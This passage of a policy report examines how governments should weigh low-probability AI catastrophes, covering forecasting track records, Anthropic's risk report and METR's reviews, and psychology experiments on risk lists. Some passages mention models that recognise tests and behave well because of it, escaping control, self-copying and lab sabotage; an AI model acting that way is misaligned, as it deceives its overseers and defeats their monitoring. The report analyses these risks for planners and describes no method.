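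The dispute matters more when officials judge a single measure instead of the risk as a whole. Suppose AI catastrophe has a 1% chance and a research grant would reduce that by one part in 10,000. The grant then has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Kosonen considers this the strongest argument for ignoring such causes, but she describes a case in which it fails, where many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an approaching asteroid. If 100,000 interceptors each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, launching them all would succeed more than 99% of the time. If every operator ignored a chance that small, nobody would launch and the asteroid would hit. A finance ministry that assessed AI safety one grant at a time could make the same mistake, rejecting every part of a programme that would be worth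 funding as a whole.

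## How far can the label "unlikely" be trusted for AI?

Calculating expected loss requires a probability, which for AI catastrophes usually comes from the judgement of experts or forecasters. Their past forecasts give some idea of how good that judgement is. Several surprises in the same direction suggest that forecasters misjudged something, though a single surprise proves little.

### The 2022 tournament

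The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. Over four stages, participants had incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved others' predictions. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

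The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that individual estimates differed far more than these medians. A quarter of the specialists gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

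Nobody can check those estimates yet, but the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* includes the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
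| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the superforecasters' figures had been right and the four results independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. The results were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them. Even so, by the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four could not have been higher than 2.3%, the chance of the least likely one. The experts' forecasts were better, but they also gave each result less than a 50% chance.

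The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology by overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen. "Unlikely" was therefore often the right label, and the forecasters' mistakes in using it were mainly about AI.

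The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about extinction, so a planner can't use those short-term records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The institute later asked a panel of 339 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven mathematical problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster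 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

LEAP (2025), the project's survey report, contains answers that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, the community that maintains Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

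An event with a 20% chance is not very surprising when it happens, although this one came early in the period. The forecasters may also have been answering a narrower question than whether AI could find a proof. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute said so, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, gave AI a 2% chance by 2027, mainly because of the two-year wait, then 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. For the one problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the Clay institute's announcement. With a similar delay, the official answer for 2030 would be "no", even though the proof came out four years earlier.

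The rules of a prize would have misled an official who read "2% by 2027" as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. Forecasts on Metaculus also varied with the wording. The user isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count under those terms, because Alpöge guided the early approach.

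### Predictions that came late

People who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to 75%.

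One clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the end-of-year score, predicting 88% when the result was 81%. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, but the 65% they gave it is not a flattering score.

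Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann proof came from a different company a few months after that date. Many forecasters would have considered his remark hype, and Mayland said his forecast depended most on how seriously he took it.

Some predictions are hard to judge even afterwards. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026) had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After AI systems proved dozens of theorems, she decided she had been wrong, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. She had also forecast the length of software tasks AI could complete, and by early March that forecast was already too low.

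These records suggest that typical forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress and that some of the boldest have overestimated it. The records do not support a simple rule such as doubling every estimate.

### How quickly a forecast can change

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

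In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

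All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If a government had used that forecast to label automated AI research "unlikely before 2028", the label would have been out of date by autumn. Any estimate of the chance of losing control of AI that relied on the label would also have been out of date, as in the earlier example where the total rose fivefold.

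The new forecast has not come true yet, and it relies heavily on one report. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling. They also favour pausing or slowing AI development, which gives them a reason to stress urgency. The group moved its dates later after *AI 2027* and then earlier again, so a government that rewrote its national plan after each revision would have done so repeatedly in less than two years.

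### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated what AI could do may not have underestimated the chance of catastrophe. For example, a model that wins an Olympiad medal may still be easy to shut down. How much those past underestimates should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on why the forecaster thought it was unlikely.

One adviser might say that loss of control is unlikely by 2030 because AI will still be too weak. The tournament results and the Riemann proof are direct evidence against that reasoning. A second adviser might expect powerful AI but think that engineers will keep it under control, and the mathematics results don't contradict her. Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on the first adviser's assumption about AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was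 about twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, though still only 1%.

Experts gave much higher figures under the broader definition of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues used. In their Delphi study, experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and then revised their own, over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming that organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves, and 21% for weapons and cyber attacks. Even with practical mitigations, the experts put all 24 risks above 5%, where the second-highest band on the UK's likelihood scale begins.

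The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. These thresholds differ greatly in severity. If the first two were equally bad, each life would be worth only $100,000. An expert who expected AI to cause a costly financial crash could give the same answer as one who expected a million people to die, so the percentages are weak evidence of how likely mass death is.

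The estimates also depend on which experts took part. People who agree to spend three rounds rating AI risks are probably more worried about AI than other specialists are, and many of the participants also co-authored the study. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4%, accounts for chance variation in who answered but not for a shared bias. Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

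A planner also cannot add the 24 figures together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study provides better evidence that specialists do not consider these harms remote than it does for any particular probability. Its five-year period ends in late 2030, when people will be able to check at least the deaths and financial losses.

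### When the reasoning behind a small number may be wrong

Another problem with very small probabilities is that they hold only if the argument behind them is sound, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a million chance could have relied on a false theory, left something out of the model, or made a mistake in the arithmetic. The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator for which physicists had calculated tiny probabilities of disaster.

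If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an AI company argues that the chance of a model escaping its control is one in a million. A reviewer is 99% sure that the argument is sound and thinks that, if it is not, the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

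The overall probability is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the company's figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the company refined its calculation and got one in a billion, the overall probability would still be about 1 in 100,000. The company could do more good by asking outsiders to look for flaws in the argument. Even if their checks made the reviewer 99.9% sure that the argument was sound, the overall probability would be twice the company's original figure.

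Under the same assumptions, the adjustment matters much less for larger probabilities, lowering an estimate of 10% only to 9.9%. When the argument is less reliable, though, the adjustment can lower a high estimate substantially. If an argument gives catastrophe a 50% chance but has only a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if it is unsound, the overall risk is about 35%. The formula therefore gives no general reason to expect the worst.

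Its weak point is the second half, since nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and if the chance of escape were one in a million anyway, the flaw would make no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is mistaken, so that chance always has to be guessed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 1 in 91,000 as a measurement, but it doesn't justify the original estimate of one in a million, which assumes that the chance of a mistake is practically zero. The AI Futures Project's experience in November shows why that assumption is risky. Its forecasters had spent months improving a model that then gave a probability of less than 4% for what they believe happened.

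### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI forecasting as an academic exercise and think it may help companies, but they consider estimates of extinction risk "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many drivers, but no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps much in estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. Researchers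 have no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. They are left with personal judgement, which produces estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record would not solve the problem, they say, because scoring can hardly detect people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the two predicted different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the accurate one was 95% likely to have the better score under a common scoring rule. If they predicted the same events, luck would matter less and the number would be nearer 100,000, still far more than the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament.

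They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. The tournament results do not refute this, since forecasters could underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate the risk of extinction.

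Their political argument is that governments owe people reasons for burdensome policies. If a government stopped companies from releasing open-weight models, it would have to explain why they should bear that burden, and citing forecasters' probability estimate of 3% would not be much of an explanation.

Defenders of forecasting reply that if nobody can justify 3%, nobody can justify 0.01% or "highly unlikely" either, and that a minister who spends nothing on a risk is still acting as though it were small. They add that explicit numbers make people accountable. The institute could not have shown that superforecasters underestimated AI if they had written "doubtful" instead of 2.3%. A government can also look for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so it doesn't have to decide which one is right.

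Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument when a government wants to impose a heavy burden and its main evidence is a single estimate of the probability of extinction. Their argument is weaker against precautions that impose little burden, which can be worthwhile whether that probability is 0.38% or 3%. It also doesn't justify leaving AI catastrophe out of a main assessment on the grounds that it is improbable, since officials who do this are relying on a probability estimate too, usually an unpublished one.

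### Anthropic's low rating

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report. The rating depends on a chain of claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This means Anthropic thinks a model is very unlikely to have seriously harmful goals across many situations without the company knowing.

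Four arguments support that claim. Anthropic concludes from its experience with earlier models, and from its tests of the current ones, that such misalignment is "unlikely". Two arguments about how it trains models reach only "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on whether the same mistake could undermine several of them. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and each argument cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1%, but if they overlapped so much that together they counted as one, it would be 25%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests and behave well because of it. That would affect the evidence from testing more than the evidence about training.

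METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

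METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no independent data. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

Why experts rate a risk as low matters more to a planner than whether they agree on the rating. If a risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, provided the safeguards keep up. If it is low because models are not yet capable enough, the rating will become outdated, and the record of AI forecasts suggests that this could happen sooner than most experts expect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, which makes it hard to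 put a confident limit on the risk even for a few months.

In November, METR reported on another part of Anthropic's assessment, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

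## Does a separate list raise or lower attention to a risk?

An accurate probability does little good if readers ignore it or overreact to it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how the presentation of a risk changes people's estimates of its probability, and sometimes what they do about it. Naming a danger usually makes people think it is more likely, but attaching a small probability to each of its causes can have the opposite effect. In most of these experiments, researchers changed the contents of a list instead of comparing one list with two, so the results are only indirect evidence about handling risks separately.

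### Causes missing from a list

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they published two years earlier on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. Their diagram of why a car might fail to start had six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Ninety-three saw the full diagram, and two smaller groups saw versions with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

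| Who saw the shortened diagram | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share if they had noticed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starter, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starter, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The students who saw the full diagram assigned 8% of failures to "other". In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 of every 100 failures, and the students who saw the shortened diagram moved only six of those to "other". The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures to "other" and the students about a sixth, though the groups of mechanics were very small. In a second study, people who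 saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

These results are the best experimental support for listing rare dangers by name. The AI entry in the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis leaves out loss of control, and few readers are likely to think of it themselves. The "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick recommended would help only partly, because the car diagram already had one. A separate list has the same weakness for anyone who reads only the main register, because the rare dangers are missing from it.

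The amount of detail under each branch of the diagram made little difference, so mentioning a danger may be enough to draw attention to it. But people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the diagram showed them as two branches instead of one. An official could therefore make loss of control look more serious, without any new evidence, by listing sudden and gradual versions separately.

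Neighbouring entries also affect estimates. The same team asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. One group first learned that road accidents killed 50,000, and another that electrocution killed 1,000. The second group gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. Officials may similarly give a higher estimate of the harm from loss of control just after discussing pandemics than just after discussing chatbot errors.

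### Why naming the parts of a danger makes it seem likelier

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

The support for a description is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. Suppose an official finds support of 1 for "AI causes a national emergency" and 9 for "it does not". The judged probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the entry instead names three ways the emergency could happen, and the official finds support of 0.6 for each, the total support rises to 1.8 and the judged probability to about 17%. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. Unpacking "it does not" has the opposite effect. If a company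 describes each of its safeguards in detail, support for "it does not" might rise from 9 to 12, and the judged probability of an emergency would fall from 10% to about 8%.

Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

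Another of their experiments resembles what happens when separate departments assess separate risks. Each of 52 doctors in Tel Aviv estimated the chance of one outcome for the same heart attack patient. The four possible outcomes ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of them had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. If four departments each estimated the chance of a different AI future, their combined figures could show a similar excess. *Medicine in words and numbers* tested three other cases and found that the excess grew when the list of diagnoses was longer, whether people answered in words, numbers or both.

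The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto who were asked about survival gave the heart attack patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and those asked about death gave him a 21% chance of dying, for a total of 99%. A yes-or-no question about a clearly defined loss of control may therefore inflate estimates less than separate questions about ten scenarios.

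Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four other conditions, 32% did, although the symptoms were the same.

None of this shows that a longer list gives a better answer. A reminder can correct an oversight, but the Tel Aviv doctors overestimated all four outcomes compared with published figures. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For a risk register, that would mean describing AI risks and flooding at similar length and dividing them into similar numbers of scenarios.

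### When detail makes a danger seem less likely

In later experiments, unpacking did not always raise estimates. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, by Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, reports that listing typical examples of a category did not change people's estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". They may have thought mainly about the listed diseases, which kill fewer people than the ones that would otherwise have come to mind. An entry on loss of control that opened with its strangest scenario could lower readers' estimates in the same way.

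The variety of examples also affects how likely people think an event is. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. People gave higher estimates when the examples were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki than when they were Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. This suggests that a list of three versions of a self-copying AI system would raise estimates of AI risk less than a list containing one such system, a case of sabotage inside a laboratory and a gradual loss of human influence.

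Extra detail can also make an event seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011) often found this effect in the six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, especially when people already had the details in mind. They attribute it to the effort of processing a complicated description, which people take as a sign that the event is improbable. AI specialists already know most of the ways a system might escape control, so a long list of them might lower their estimates while raising those of other readers.

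A list that gives a probability for each cause has a different problem. It can make the overall risk seem less likely, which the psychologists Karmarkar and Kupor named the Unlikelihood Effect. In one of their experiments, people learned they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read how the 58% divided among seven kinds of flea, at around 8% each, and they judged the infection less likely than people who saw only the total.

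Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed these experiments and found that much of the effect came from a minority of participants who gave very low figures, while most answered close to the correct total. In a new experiment, 200 people explained their answers, and some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. The effect was large among people who did not mention the 58% total and absent among those who did. This is only a correlation, because people may have made up their reasons after giving a low answer.

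The twenty developments in the earlier example, each with a 2% chance, would make a list of this kind. Most readers might recognize that the combined chance is higher, but some would probably remember only the 2%. Printing the combined probability beside the entries would take almost no effort.

### Neglect and overreaction

Slovic and colleagues report that when students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often Americans died from 41 causes, they generally overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. On average, they guessed that botulism killed 183 people a year, when it killed about two, and that strokes killed about 7,100, when they killed about 209,000. The errors followed press coverage closely. Two newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as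 many people.

Yet people often don't protect themselves against dangers whose frequency they exaggerate. In insurance experiments that McClelland, Schulze and Coursey published in 1993, some people offered nothing to insure against a rare loss, while others offered far more than the expected loss to insure against the same one. The average of two such groups can look reasonable even though few people would offer anything close to it. If half of a committee would spend nothing on a plan for loss of control and half would spend £20 million, the average of £10 million hides the disagreement.

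Two other lines of work help explain the split. The economist Howard Kunreuther has argued that people ignore a danger if its probability falls below a threshold of concern. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the opposite error, in which people find an outcome so frightening that they hardly consider how likely it is.

Considering a risk over a longer period may move it above the threshold for attention. A fatal accident occurred about once in every 3.5 million car journeys in the United States, which may be why many drivers saw little point in wearing a seat belt. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 journeys, the chance of death was about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury was 33%. In a small pilot study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable towards seat belts than those who considered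 the risk of a single journey. The researchers did not know whether this change in attitude would last or lead anyone to wear a seat belt.

Officials could also state the chance of an AI danger over a longer period, but the chance of a flood rises with time too, so a fair comparison has to use the same period for both.

A vivid story can also make a remote danger harder to ignore, but people may then give it too much attention. According to Slovic and colleagues, scientists who publicly raised the remote possibility that genetic engineering could create dangerous organisms soon regretted it, because people debating the danger lost sight of how hypothetical it was. Stories can also leave out the policy choice. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people write about how a policy might affect their own lives. The tool made the consequences concrete, but in the first study,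 13% of the responses about its failings described a focus on a personal predicament instead of science funding, the policy at issue. A minister who reads about one family during an AI-caused blackout may likewise learn little about who has the authority to disconnect a data centre.

### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Critics of separate attention to AI catastrophe worry more that it distracts from other problems than that it inflates the danger. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords similarly said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

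*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how the displacement could happen. If funders ranked projects only by how much they reduced the risk of future catastrophe, research on biased or unreliable systems would automatically rank lower. Governments would also stop consulting the people who knew most about those harms. The paper describes what would follow from a narrow definition of AI safety and does not measure what funders have done. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another of the critics' claims, that talk of extinction drives investment and hype, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk.

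One large study has tested the distraction claim directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the UK. One group read five news items about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

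The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently:

- **Capability:** ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points out of five in the first study. The third found a smaller rise that was not significant after correction for the number of tests.
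- **Impact:** the second study found a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest study found no effect.
- **Likelihood:** neither study that measured it found a significant change after correction.

The fall in perceived impact is the only result that suggests distraction, and it did not recur. In every group, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two as about equal. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 has little room to rate human extinction higher.

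The experiments are good evidence that a single reader can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. But a department with a fixed budget of £10 million for AI harms can give £2 million to loss of control only by spending £2 million less on something else. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of speeches and summits. And surveys in two rich countries cannot detect whether existential fears in the global North draw attention away from people already suffering elsewhere, which *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises as a possible problem.

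*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still describes the question as contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

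Stories about speculative harms may broaden people's concerns. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) asked people to name possible harms from medical AI. Worse health, loss of a service and breaches of privacy made up 79% of the control group's answers. By the study's measure of diversity, that group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about five kinds of harm, compared with about eight for people who read a story and thirteen for those who also discussed it interactively. The stories were about healthcare, not the end of humanity, so they might not have the same effect in a workshop on loss of control.

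### From a reader's judgement to a budget

In the earlier example, the minister's officials put the chance of needing an AI shutdown plan at 2% over five years. The experiments suggest that she would take this risk more seriously if the document she already reads listed it by name, in about as much detail as the entry on floods. She would probably take it less seriously if officials split it into ten routes with a 0.2% chance each and gave no total. Her response to a frightening scenario without a probability is harder to predict, because she might overspend or dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

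Expertise alone would not protect her advisers from these effects, since mechanics and doctors showed them in their own fields. But the participants worked alone, from brief descriptions, with nothing at stake. Experts on the UK's panels challenge one another's estimates and can take more time, which should catch some omissions unless everyone on the panel started from the same incomplete list. The laboratory results are therefore a reasonable warning about the direction of these effects in government, but a poor guide to their size. Slovic and colleagues thought that people might mislead themselves through "casual decisions they make about how to organize their knowledge", and dividing risks between two lists is such a decision.

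The experiments did not track whether listed risks later received an owner or a budget, or led to a changed plan, and the few organisational cases available are ambiguous. The Government Office for Science moved superintelligence from its wildcards to a main scenario, which shows that a risk on a separate list can later gain attention. But AI had advanced so much in the meantime that the office might have made the same change without the list. OpenAI's research list already included the undermining of safeguards, but the company greatly extended its monitoring only after the Hugging Face break-in. In the UK, loss of control has an owner even though it has no entry in the National Risk Register.

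An audit could provide better evidence. It might compare twenty risks from a separate list with twenty similarly scored risks from a main register, recording after two years whether each had a named owner, how much funding it had received and whether anyone had changed a plan because of it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because officials may put a risk on the separate list for the same reasons they are reluctant to fund it.

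## What happened when other fields set extreme cases apart?

Other fields have set extreme cases apart for decades, and governments can learn from their experience. British officials planned for a very large influenza pandemic and, separately, for a small outbreak of any other infectious disease. Nuclear regulators distinguished the accidents a plant had to withstand from worse ones, and climate scientists publish extreme outcomes beside the range they consider likely. The pandemic and nuclear arrangements were both followed by disasters, so their faults are well documented but easy to exaggerate in hindsight.

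### Influenza and everything else

Before Covid-19, the UK's national risk assessment had only two scenarios for human infectious disease. The 2019 edition allowed for 820,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic but only 200 from an emerging infectious disease, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024). The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) puts the UK death toll from Covid-19 at more than 200,000, over a thousand times the 2019 figure for an emerging infectious disease.

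Officials chose the small figure because they underestimated the impact of a new disease, not its likelihood. Their expert committee had called an outbreak "likely" and "probable", while warning that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. But the health department relied on a single precedent, the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which had not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. Planners could infer from it that no new disease except influenza would cause one. For influenza, officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, or about 14% over five years.

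Officials also assumed that there would be no countermeasures against influenza, because their effect would depend on the virus, but that basic contact tracing would bring an outbreak of an emerging disease under control. Nobody assessed a new disease that reached pandemic scale and needed contact tracing from the start, so departments had little reason to build testing and tracing systems for a whole population.

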